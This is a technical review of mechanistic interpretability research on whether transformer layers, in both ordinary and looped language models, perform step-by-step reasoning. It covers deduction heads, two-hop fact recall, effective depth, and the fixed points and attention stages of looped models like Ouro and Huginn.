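The model is at node 2, and the next node down the chain is 9, so it writes 9. To write the node after that, it runs again and repeats the climb from the goal.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do this "deduction heads". Each one attends to the edge that ends at the node just found and copies that edge's starting node. Layers 2, 3 and 4 therefore repeat the same operation, but each layer had to learn it separately during training. By contrast, the one-layer transformer that Yang and colleagues trained on a similar task writes out each step of its climb and uses the same head every time.

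To test this account, the researchers used causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input where it should carry the same information. For layer 3, they used pairs of trees with the same node two levels above the goal. If the head passes on only that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept nearly all its performance. A head that did nothing would also pass this test, but only attention can fetch a node from another position, and each layer has only one head.

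A path of more than five edges is too long for the five layers that can climb. The model partly overcomes this limit by climbing from several nodes at once. It stores pieces of the path at the positions of spare tokens, such as commas, and then, at the final position, joins the pieces that overlap. When the researchers replaced the vectors at the spare positions after layer 4, predictions did not change for paths of up to four edges, hardly changed for five, and clearly got worse for longer paths.

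On long paths, the heads in the last two layers also raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own, which is a reasonable guess when the goal is far away. The repeated climb therefore explains short paths almost completely but long ones only partly. The analysis covered only inputs that list the edges from the bottom of the tree upwards.

### Two facts in one pass

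Pretrained models face a comparable problem with facts they learned in training. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall that Lennon was married to Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions like this. They dropped any question that a model could answer from a shortened version, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", because the model would not need the first step to answer it.

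They used a method called Patchscopes to see what a vector encoded. They copied the vector into a second prompt containing short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and let the model describe the next item. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they counted Lennon as readable from that vector. The table gives the average layer at which each name first became readable, for questions the models answered correctly.

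| Model | Layers in total | Linking name, at the end of "Imagine" | Answer, at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |

A two-step process would produce this order. But across the six models, the linking name was readable in 46–75% of these questions and the answer in 71–86%, so the two averages do not cover the same questions. The test was also lenient, because the researchers tried each vector in every layer of the second prompt and took three continuations each time.

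Biran and colleagues also examined questions that a model got wrong although it could state both facts. They suspected that the model sometimes identifies Lennon too late, in layers above those that could retrieve his spouse's name. To test this, they invented back-patching. They saved a vector from a later layer, reran the question, and put the vector into an earlier layer at the same position, so that the layers in between could process it again.

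Depending on the model and the position, this corrected 32–66% of the wrong answers. An answer counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. With so many attempts per question, some of the corrections may come from the disturbance itself.

The back-patching results support the idea that the two lookups happen at different depths and that later layers are worse at some lookups, but they don't show that both lookups work the same way. Biran and colleagues started with the hypothesis that the model uses the same kind of fact retrieval twice, but they did not compare the heads and MLPs that retrieve Lennon with those that retrieve Ono.

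### Different subtasks at different depths

A task can also combine different kinds of steps. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on tasks that combine two operations, such as finding a word's opposite and capitalising it. The prompt contained five examples of the whole task, such as "fast" followed by "Slow", without the intermediate answer, "slow".

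The researchers blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer onward. When the block began at the first layer, the model had no way to infer the task. When it began somewhat later, the model often gave an intermediate answer such as "slow", and when it began later still, the model gave "Slow". The model had therefore picked up one rule from the examples before the other. This experiment shows when the model picks up the rules, but not when it applies them. To study that, the researchers used the logit lens. The intermediate answer was strongest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later.

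They also tested whether the model represents the two rules separately. They averaged the residual vector at the last position over many prompts for the combined task, then inserted it into a prompt that contained a single word and no examples. A score of 1 means that the vector helped the model with one of the operations as much as five examples would. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average over six tasks was 0.66, but it hides a wide range:

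| Combined task | Score for the first operation | Score for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Capital city, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Choose the last item, then name its capital city | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Choose the adjective, then give its opposite | 0.38 | 0.94 |

The score for finding an opposite was above 0.9 whether that step came first or second, so the score depends more on the operation than on its position. These results are good evidence that models do different work at different depths. They provide little evidence about whether models repeat the same computation, because each task consists of two different operations.

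Logic problems could test whether models repeat a computation, since the same kind of inference can occur twice in one problem. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and Pan, 2026) used prompts such as "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is" with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the two-step version, one of the facts is the result of an expression, as in "B is A and True".

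In the one-step problems, they removed the MLP outputs layer by layer at different parts of the prompt. In the 36-layer model, removal mattered most in layers 0–8 at the stated facts and in layers 10–16 at the expression. At the final word, it mattered mainly in layers 24, 30 and 33, but also in layer 13. Patching the residual stream showed that the information moved from the word "True" to the closing bracket and then to the final word.

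Part of this order would appear in almost any task. Once attention has copied a fact to later tokens, changing the vector at the fact's own position can no longer affect the answer, so early parts of a prompt stop affecting the answer at a lower layer than late parts do. Chen and colleagues report that their phases also appear in two-step problems. If so, the phases are probably stages of reading a prompt and producing an answer, not one phase per inference.

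### Stages that every token passes through once

Researchers have described similar phases in text that involves no reasoning at all. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Apart from the first layer, and in some models the last, the damage was small, and the models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token. Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

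1. The earliest layers join tokens into words and names.
2. The following layers build up features of the text, such as facts about the people it mentions.
3. From about halfway, the layers turn these features into candidates for the next token.
4. The last layers remove candidates that no longer fit.

They add that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that stages can overlap. Swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. If layer 12 depended on the result of layer 11, swapping them should severely damage the output. Most neighbouring middle layers therefore cannot form a strict chain in ordinary text.

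Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, divide the model into three stages instead. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, tokens exchange information widely. In the middle layers, the vector of the first token, usually a marker that begins the text, becomes hundreds or thousands of times larger than the others. Many heads then attend to that token, which adds almost nothing to their output, so these heads have little effect. In about the last 15% of the layers, attention shifts to nearby tokens and the model settles on its prediction.

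The layer where the middle stage begins depends on the model rather than the problem. In Pythia 410M, it was layer 5 whatever the input. When the researchers removed one MLP's contribution to the first token in LLaMA 3 8B, the stage failed to form. The model's design also matters. According to *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026), models that can directly scale down their attention output show no clear middle stage of this kind.

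This account still leaves room for the second half of a two-fact question. In LLaMA 3 8B, the information about Lennon reaches the end of the question at around layer 10, well inside the stage where mixing supposedly stops. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues counted a head as attending to the first token if that token received 30% of its attention on average, so such a head can still direct most of its attention to the rest of the text.

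A more recent proposal is that reasoning happens in the middle layers. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied sequences that follow the same pattern in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a probe on one set of words to recognise the pattern from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other set. The probe did best in the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to identify.

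The researchers also scored attention heads by whether they combine information or preserve it, and found most of the combining heads in the middle layers. Removing those heads from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model lowered its accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing the preserving heads lowered it least. The scores are based only on the size of each head's output over time, so they cannot show what a head combined.

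A token passes through all of these stages once in a forward pass, so they recur at every token of any text, whether a chain of thought or a recipe. But a reasoning step repeated within one pass should recur more often when the problem has more steps, and what a layer looks up should depend on what an earlier layer found. The tree model meets both conditions; its layer 3 looks up node 5 only because layer 2 has just found it. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) defines useful depth by the second condition and reports that trained models meet it when they infer a rule from examples.

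### Do harder problems use more layers?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested the first condition in large pretrained models and found no sign of it. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They focused on math because earlier studies had found that removing or reordering layers hurts performance most on math problems.

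Csordás and colleagues first skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers did. In the second half, it changed the current prediction but had little effect on other layers and almost none on later tokens. At about the same depth, the logit lens's predictions began to match the model's final prediction. The researchers conclude that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token and computes few results for other layers to use.

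They then asked whether this picture changes with the difficulty of the problem. With $e_l$ as the importance of layer $l$, measured by how much skipping it affects later tokens, they defined a depth score

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

In a model with three layers of importance 3, 2 and 1, the score is $(3+4+3)/6 \approx 1.7$. If the importances were 1, 2 and 3, it would be about 2.3. If a model used deeper layers for harder problems, the score would rise with difficulty. The score stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across questions that required different numbers of facts.

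Two further experiments supported the same conclusion. In a chain of arithmetic, Csordás and colleagues erased the information at one token from a given layer upwards. If the model did the steps in order, the numbers for the last step should matter until a later layer than those for the first. Instead, all the numbers stopped mattering at about the middle of the model. They also trained linear maps to predict the vectors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model did the same work in smaller steps.

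That last result is compatible with step-by-step computation. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports that small transformers spread a fixed procedure over however many layers they have, but predict less accurately below a minimum depth. A procedure can consist of real steps even if each step takes two layers in one model and four in another.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended the negative finding to Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models did not use their depth more fully when they were larger, trained to reason at length, or given harder tasks.

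Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that these measurements were too coarse because they averaged over all the tokens of an answer. A harder problem may need a longer worked solution without needing more computation at any one token. They therefore used questions with one-word answers. Each question is a short story about a family, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and the model has to combine between two and ten relationships to say how two people are related.

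In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters, the logit lens showed the correct answer emerging several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference and answered poorly anyway. Patching showed that models generally used more layers to move information between tokens when the story was longer, starting earlier rather than finishing later. This is some evidence that the number of layers a model uses varies with difficulty, but the pattern does not look like one layer or group of layers handling each relationship.

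The pattern was clearer after Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, but it depended on the training method. When they adjusted all the weights, the larger models solved longer stories in later layers. When they made only small adjustments to the attention weights, the models solved stories of every length at about the same depth. Yet only the lightly adjusted models could handle stories with 11 to 15 relationships, which were longer than any in training. The researchers suggest that the others had already used all their layers. The longest stories may be easier than they look, because they contain more brothers and sisters, who often leave the answer unchanged.

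### Answers that come before the linking fact

A chain of several facts gives the model more chances to skip a step. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions that require two, three or four facts. They kept questions for which the model knew every single fact and also got the full question right. For Llama 3 8B, the first linking name and the answer became readable at these average layers:

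| Facts needed | First linking name | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

With two facts, the order matches Biran and colleagues' finding. With four, the answer comes first, which a strict layer-by-layer chain cannot explain. The older model GPT-J did not show this reversal on average with four facts. Its first linking name appeared at layer 5.37 and the answer at layer 9.47.

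Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many related names at once, based on all the words so far, and that attention in later layers picks out the answer. The usual order in two-fact questions would then be only the most likely outcome. They argue that back-patching also fits their account, because it gives the early layers another chance to recall the right name. If so, its success is consistent with both accounts.

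An early trace of the answer might also be a guess. A question about the continent of someone's birth country has only a few possible answers. Requiring the model to know each separate fact does not rule out such guesses, but the shortened questions that Biran and colleagues used can catch at least some of them. Liu and colleagues found that disturbing the early layers at the end of the question hurt GPT-J's answers more than disturbing the position of the person or thing the question was about. Llama 3 8B showed the opposite pattern, so the stronger model seems to depend less on this kind of early recall.

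Shortcuts can account for a large share of correct answers. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which accuracy fell almost threefold after researchers removed questions that a model could answer by direct association. Successful models formed a representation of the linking name on questions without a shortcut, but tended not to when a shortcut was available.

### Which findings really conflict?

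Biran and colleagues disagree less with Csordás and colleagues than it seems. In all six models that Biran and colleagues tested, both names first became readable in the first half of the layers or close to the midpoint. A model could therefore look up two facts in order and use the second half of its layers only to refine its prediction. The depth score would also miss part of the lookup, because it counts a layer's effect on later tokens, while the second fact mainly affects the next token.

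Shortcuts may also explain part of the flat depth scores. Csordás and colleagues took their factual questions from the same collection as Liu and colleagues. If a model answers some of the four-fact questions by association, it does not need more layers for them.

Other results come from different situations. The tree model learned only to find paths, and finding each path requires the same operation several times. Lad and colleagues measured predictions on ordinary text, where few tokens depend on a chain of intermediate results.

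Two conflicts remain. In Llama 3 8B, the order in which names appear for chains of three or more facts contradicts a simple extension of the two-fact account, which Biran and colleagues expected to hold. Studies also disagree on whether pretrained models use more of their depth for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no effect and Curth and colleagues found a limited one, but they used different tasks and measures.

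The cause may lie in training more than in the transformer design. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on math problems and examined four examples in detail. These models used deeper layers for later steps of a calculation, whereas a pretrained Llama model mostly did not, even after further training on such problems. The effect was strongest in a design that runs the same layers repeatedly, which makes an operation learned once available at every depth.

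## When the same layers run in a loop, do they do the same job each time?

A looped model runs the same block of layers repeatedly for each token, so a head can run again on vectors that already include its earlier results. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) calls this a "vertical" chain of thought because the extra computation adds depth without making the text longer.

Because the weights are shared, the same parts run in every pass through the block, but they may not behave the same way each time. Each pass changes the vectors that a head reads, so the same head could attend to the previous token in the first pass and to a distant fact in the third. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) notes that heads in looped image models switch jobs like this.

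### Two ways to supply the prompt

Looped language models differ in how the prompt reaches the loop. In a carry loop, the prompt enters once, as the starting vectors $h_0$, and each later pass sees only what the previous one produced:

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t).$$

In a re-read loop, a few ordinary layers first turn the prompt into vectors $e$. The loop starts from random vectors and receives $e$ again at every pass:

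$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, e).$$

| Model | Prompt supplied | Layers in the loop | Layers outside it | Passes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Once | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Ouro-2.6B | Once | 48 | 0 | 4 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | Once | 25 | 3 | Up to 20 |
| Huginn (3.5B) | At every pass | 4 | 4 | 32 on average |
| Parcae-1.3B | At every pass | 8 | 16 | 8 on average |
| Retrofitted Llama (1B) | At every pass | 6 | 8 | 32 on average |

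Retrofitted models are ordinary models, such as Llama or OLMo, that researchers converted to run their layers in a loop. LoopUS was also converted, from a Qwen model, but it supplies the prompt only once.

The training objectives also differ, according to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026). Ouro's objective scores the prediction after every pass, so the model learns to produce a usable answer each time. The objective for retrofitted models scores only the prediction after the last pass, and the number of passes is chosen at random.

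### What it means for a loop to settle

After many passes through a loop, each layer can end up producing nearly the same output every time. Suppose a loop has two layers, the first halves a number, the second adds 3, and the loop starts at 0. The layers produce 0 and 3 in the first pass, 1.5 and 4.5 in the second, and 2.25 and 5.25 in the third. Their outputs approach 3 and 6, so in later passes the first layer still halves the number to about 3 and the second still raises it to about 6.

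Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, call this a cyclic fixed point. If $B_1, \ldots, B_k$ are the layers of the block, the loop has settled at $X'$ when

$$B_k(\ldots B_2(B_1(X'))\ldots) = X'.$$

Applying $B_1$ to both sides shows that a full pass through the loop starting at layer 2 also leaves $B_1(X')$ unchanged. The same argument works for every other layer, so each layer has its own fixed point, and these points may differ.

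Blayney and colleagues tested whether real models settle by running four of them for 128 passes on 256 school math problems with written solutions. At each pass, they measured how far each layer's output was from its output at the 128th pass. The distance shrank quickly in Huginn, retrofitted Llama and a 770-million-parameter Parcae model, but Ouro-1.4B's outputs kept drifting. In the usual setting, only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens followed other patterns, such as circling through a series of states.

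#### Why attention settles too

Once the vectors stop changing, the attention weights must stop changing as well. Let $X_t$ be the vectors that enter a given layer at pass $t$, and $S(X_t)$ the attention map that one of its heads computes from them. Blayney and colleagues prove that

$$\|S(X_t) - S(X_{t-1})\| \le L\,\frac{2B\kappa}{\sqrt d}\,\|X_t - X_{t-1}\|.$$

Here $B$ is an upper limit on the size of the vectors, $\kappa$ is the size of the matrix that compares queries with keys, $d$ is the number of entries in a query, and $L$ limits how sharply the softmax can respond. None of these changes from pass to pass. If together they give a factor of 4, a change of 0.01 in the vectors can change the attention map by at most 0.04. Two layers of an ordinary model have no such limit between them.

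Steady vectors guarantee steady attention, but attention can stay steady while the MLPs change the vectors. Small changes can also add up over many passes.

#### Why supplying the prompt again helps

The toy loop settles because it halves the old number before adding 3. If it kept the whole number, it would grow by 3 at every pass and never settle. Blayney and colleagues use a similar approximation for some looped models,

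$$x_{t+1} \approx A x_t + B e,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are now matrices that act on the old vector and the prompt. The loop can settle only if the spectral radius of $A$, which measures how much the matrix magnifies vectors when applied repeatedly, is below 1.

They tested this by training small Parcae-style models that differed mainly in this radius. The models were trained with at most 16 passes and tested with up to 128. With a radius of 0.25, the vectors stayed stable and the models predicted text equally well with any number of passes. With a radius of 1, the vectors kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the 16 passes used in training.

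In untrained 12-layer models, supplying the prompt again made most designs settle, but not the one with Ouro's arrangement of rescaling steps. Ouro's drift may therefore come from its rescaling as well as from receiving the prompt only once.

### Has Ouro settled or not?

Olszowiec and colleagues reach a different conclusion about one version of Ouro. They defined a step as the change in a token's vector from one pass to the next, and counted a token as settled if its average step in the last third of the loop was less than a quarter as large as in the first third. By this rule, 93–96% of tokens settled in Ouro-2.6B, but only 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B.

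Blayney and colleagues tested the smaller model for fixed points, so the two studies mostly agree on that model. The studies also differ in the number of passes. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six passes, which gives five steps, so their rule compares only the fifth step with the first.

A loop's steps can keep shrinking without the loop ever settling. Suppose the steps have lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, all in the same direction. The fifth step is a fifth as long as the first, so the token counts as settled. But the vector has moved only about 2.3 units by then, and it will move another 3.1 by pass 128. Blayney and colleagues observed something similar in Ouro-1.4B, whose steps kept shrinking although its vectors did not approach a fixed point. Ouro-2.6B could in principle pass the first test and fail the second.

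The short test is more relevant to an Ouro model that stops after its usual four passes. The long test shows what would happen if someone ran the model longer to try to get more reasoning out of it.

### Does each pass repeat the stages of an ordinary model?

Researchers have described the layers of ordinary models as a series of stages, which differ partly in how widely attention spreads. Blayney and colleagues used a mixing score to check whether a looped model goes through such a series once, over all its passes, or again in each pass. For a text of $T$ tokens, the score of one head is

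$$\text{mixing} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{-\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}}{\log i},$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. Each term is 0 if the token puts all its attention in one place and 1 if it spreads it evenly. The sum leaves out the first token because it can attend only to itself.

For example, take a text of four tokens:

| Reading token | Attention weights | Term |
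|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 |

The mixing score is the average of the three terms, 0.5. It would be the same if token 4 attended to tokens 3 and 4 instead of tokens 1 and 2, so the score measures how widely a head spreads its attention but not which tokens it attends to.

In the looped models, the score rose and fell over the layers of the block and then followed much the same course in the next pass. The researchers also compared this course with that of an ordinary model:

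| Looped model | Compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae trained with a single pass | 0.81 |
| Ouro-1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

The two highest figures probably overstate how closely the loop resembles an ordinary model, because they include the layers before and after the loop, which make up 8 of the 14 layers in retrofitted Llama and 12 of the 18 in Parcae. Retrofitted Llama was also made from the model it is compared with. Ouro is a stricter test, since all its layers are in the loop and it was trained with the loop from the start. Its correlation was 0.64 in the first pass, higher than its average over all four passes.

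Ouro's predictions show a cycle too. When the researchers used the logit lens to read Ouro's answers to multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell and then recovered within the later passes. Each pass ends with vectors close to a next-token prediction. The early layers of the next pass return them to a more general form, and the late layers turn them into a prediction again. Ouro-2.6B goes through the attention stages twice per pass, probably because its developers built its 48 layers by duplicating the 24 of a smaller model.

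Ouro's training rewards a good prediction after every pass, which could by itself produce repeating stages. Blayney and colleagues tested this by training small models that always ran four passes, scoring only the prediction after the last. These models also developed repeating stages, so the stages can develop without scoring every pass.

Huginn is the clear exception, because its layers settle into a steady pattern that doesn't resemble an ordinary model's. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to Huginn's rescaling of the residual stream at every layer, which keeps the first token's vector from becoming large enough to draw attention away from the other tokens. When they switched off the MLP that creates this large vector in retrofitted Llama, that model's stages also stopped resembling an ordinary model's.

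The repeating stages are not specific to reasoning, so their recurrence is not evidence of reasoning steps. They looked much the same on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a description of an everyday event.

### Do attention heads change jobs between passes?

The mixing score averages over heads, so it could miss heads that trade jobs with each other. Olszowiec and colleagues followed individual heads in eight looped models, including two versions of Ouro with further training on reasoning. They described each head at each pass by an attention fingerprint of eight numbers:

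- the attention to the current token, the first token and the previous token
- the average distance it looks back
- how evenly it spreads its attention, and how many tokens receive 90% of it
- the attention to the latest five tokens, relative to an even spread
- the attention to the more recent half of the text.

They averaged these numbers over the tokens of the model's answers and put them on a common scale. They then divided the distance a head's fingerprint moved between passes by the typical distance between the fingerprints of different heads. If a head's fingerprint moves by 0.6 and those of different heads are typically 2 apart, the movement ratio is 0.3. A ratio near 0 means that a head keeps its role, and a ratio near 1 means that it changes between passes as much as two different heads typically differ.

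Averaged over five sets of prompts, the ratio ranged from 0.02 in a retrofitted OLMo model to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B. The researchers conclude that no model's heads change roles. About half of the movement in Ouro was a shift that all the heads shared, and removing it lowered Ouro-1.4B's ratio to 0.24. Much of this shift happened between the first two passes, when attention to the first token jumped from almost nothing to its final level.

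The experiment covered only the heads in the last layer of the loop. In Ouro-1.4B, any of the other 23 layers could contain heads that change roles. Blayney and colleagues found stable attention patterns across all layers, which makes widespread changes less likely, but they averaged over heads, which could hide changes in individual heads.

A fingerprint also leaves out the content of the tokens. The head that fetched the inputs in the parity model did the same job on new content at every step, and its fingerprint might hardly have changed. A head that reread the same input at every step could have an equally stable fingerprint, so the movement ratio can't distinguish a head that advances the computation from one that repeats the previous step.

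Another measurement by Olszowiec and colleagues shows that, at least in Ouro and Huginn, heads with stable overall habits attend to more relevant text in later passes. They gave the models passages that stated the answer to a question, then measured how much attention the last token of the prompt paid to that answer, in the same layer as before. In Ouro-1.4B, this attention rose over six passes from 0.12 to 1.95 times what an even spread would give. In Huginn, it rose from 0.43 to 2.04 times. In Parcae and retrofitted OLMo, it stayed close to an even spread throughout.

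### When does the answer stop changing?

If a loop works through a problem in steps, its prediction should often change until the last step is done. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the most likely next token after each pass and found the pass from which it stayed the same. For example, if the most likely tokens over five passes are 8, 6, 6, 6 and 6, the prediction settles at pass 2.

In six of the eight models (Parcae, retrofitted OLMo and the four versions of Ouro), 76–89% of answer tokens were fixed after the first pass. In LoopUS, only 33% were fixed after one pass, but 96% were fixed after two. Huginn also began at 33%, and took 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to reach 90%.

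These percentages count tokens, not problems. Many tokens in a written solution, such as the second half of a name or a number the model has just calculated, are easy to predict from the words before them. The hard decisions may be among the 11–24% that took longer. Ouro's training also encourages early answers, because the objective scores the first pass too.

Ouro's predictions took longer to become final on ordinary text. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) found that Ouro-2.6B's top prediction matched its final one for about 60% of tokens in Wikipedia articles after the first pass, and for 92% after the third.

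Olszowiec and colleagues found that in Ouro, Parcae and retrofitted OLMo, 73–88% of the total change in the probabilities came after the choice of token was fixed, mostly increasing that token's lead. Ouro has a trained gate that can stop the loop early, but the gate would not have stopped it until three to four passes after the token was fixed.

#### Later passes can make predictions worse

Olszowiec and colleagues checked whether the last prediction was the best one by having the models predict each next token of the prompt, where the correct token is known. The table shows average accuracy over five sets of prompts.

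| Model | First pass | Best pass | Last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 53.4% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 48.4% | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 47.6% | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| LoopUS | 24.0% | 42.1% | 42.0% |
| Huginn | 45.4% | 62.2% | 62.0% |

Ouro's last pass was its sixth, two more than it was trained to run. The ordinary versions were best at pass 3 or 4 and then declined. The versions trained on reasoning were often best at pass 1 or 2, so the passes beyond training don't fully explain their decline. But predicting the wording of a question is a different skill from solving it, and training on reasoning may have made these versions better at solving questions and worse at predicting their wording.

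#### A stable answer can be wrong

*Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) examined the stability of Huginn's answers separately from their correctness. The study compared the model's answers to 128 multiple-choice questions from MMLU at earlier passes with its answers at pass 32.

| Earlier pass | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then differently wrong | Same answer |
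|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 | 67 |
| 8 | 18 | 12 | 26 | 72 |
| 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 108 |
| 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 120 |

Between passes 4 and 32, the loop changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but the most common change was from one wrong answer to another. Few answers changed after pass 16. Huginn ended with 44 correct answers, not far above the 32 expected from guessing, so many of the answers that had stopped changing were wrong.

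The scores for the answer options can keep changing even when the model's answer stays the same. If four options have scores of 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the next pass raises them all by 3, their ranking doesn't change. In a larger set of questions, removing the shift common to all options reduced Luo and Yu's measure of Huginn's pass-to-pass changes by 45%. Other changes widened the top option's lead or raised the score of an option that was too far behind to win.

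### Is a settled loop still reasoning?

A loop at an exact fixed point cannot take a new reasoning step, because another pass returns the same vectors. Its heads still run at the same points in every pass, so they would meet tests for recurrence and timing, but their outputs no longer change. Any step-by-step reasoning within the loop has to happen before it reaches the fixed point. The next written token then changes the input, and the loop has something new to compute.

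#### Looking for an intermediate result in Huginn

If the early passes do contain steps, intermediate results should appear before final ones. For 2 × 3 + 1, 6 should appear before 7. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this order in Huginn. They told the model to answer immediately, ran it for 16 passes, and decoded its vectors on 67 such problems that it got right.

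The intermediate and final results rose quickly in the ranking of likely tokens at about the same time, with the final result generally higher. In most examples, their order reversed at around pass 6. The loop might have been recomputing the final result from the intermediate one, but Lu and colleagues did not test that.

The readings also depended heavily on the decoding method. At the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "friendships", while the model's own final layers turned the same vectors into digits. At the first layer, only the logit lens produced digits. Lu and colleagues therefore chose the layer that worked best for each method.

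The baseline was the word "the", which makes the rise of the two numbers hard to interpret. Once a model is predicting a number, every digit may become more likely, whether or not the model has calculated it. A digit unrelated to the problem would have been a better baseline.

Extra passes also did little for Huginn's accuracy on school math when it answered directly. Accuracy rose from 3.11% with 4 passes to 4.93% with 32, and went no higher with up to 256. When the model wrote out its reasoning, accuracy was 24.87%. Lu and colleagues report little evidence of hidden steps but do not rule them out.

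#### Facts that appear one pass later in Ouro

Wang and Reid found a clearer order in Ouro-2.6B. They decoded its vectors with the Jacobian lens, which uses how small changes at one layer affect a later one. One prompt asked for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". In the first pass, the middle layers gave words such as "footwear" and "shoe". In the second pass they gave "Italy", which does not appear in the prompt but was still readable in the third and fourth passes. For 47 + 38, "eighty" was readable at the end of the second pass, but the middle layers settled on the answer only in the fourth. An easier question, which used the Eiffel Tower to ask about the city where the French government sits, needed only one pass.

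These examples look more like a sequence of steps than Huginn's arithmetic does, although there are only a few of them. They also show a second kind of repetition. "Italy" appeared in the middle of two consecutive passes, but the lens could not trace it from one to the other. Wang and Reid argue that Ouro turns its vectors into a prediction at the end of each pass, then works out the concept again in the next.

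They tested this by replacing one concept in the vectors with another, such as one country with a different one, and checking whether the answer changed to match:

| Passes in which they replaced the concept | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |

In the failed cases where the replacement was made only in pass 2, the new answer first rose to a typical rank of 7 among all possible tokens, then fell to 44 by pass 4, while the original answer returned to first place. The same heads undid the change by running again in later passes, whereas in an ordinary model other heads can make up for a missing one.

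The model recovered when a single concept was removed in pass 2, keeping all 42 previously correct answers, but it kept only 6 when the ten directions that best described the vectors were removed. Removing ten random directions did little damage. An experimenter who removes too little, or intervenes in only one pass, could therefore wrongly conclude that the pass does nothing useful.

#### Huginn computes the same answer again

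In Huginn, a settled loop seems to do more than store its answer. When Wang and Reid cut off the prompt that each pass receives, starting at the ninth pass, the correct answer's typical rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass and then to about 40,000, roughly chance level. A stored answer should have survived longer.

Another experiment swapped the prompt partway through Huginn's 16 passes for one that differed in a single word. Huginn switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when it received the new prompt only for the last four passes. The old answer faded within about two passes. Huginn's stable answer therefore depends on recomputing it from the prompt at every pass. Four passes were enough to replace the answer, so these questions do not seem to need 16 steps in a row.

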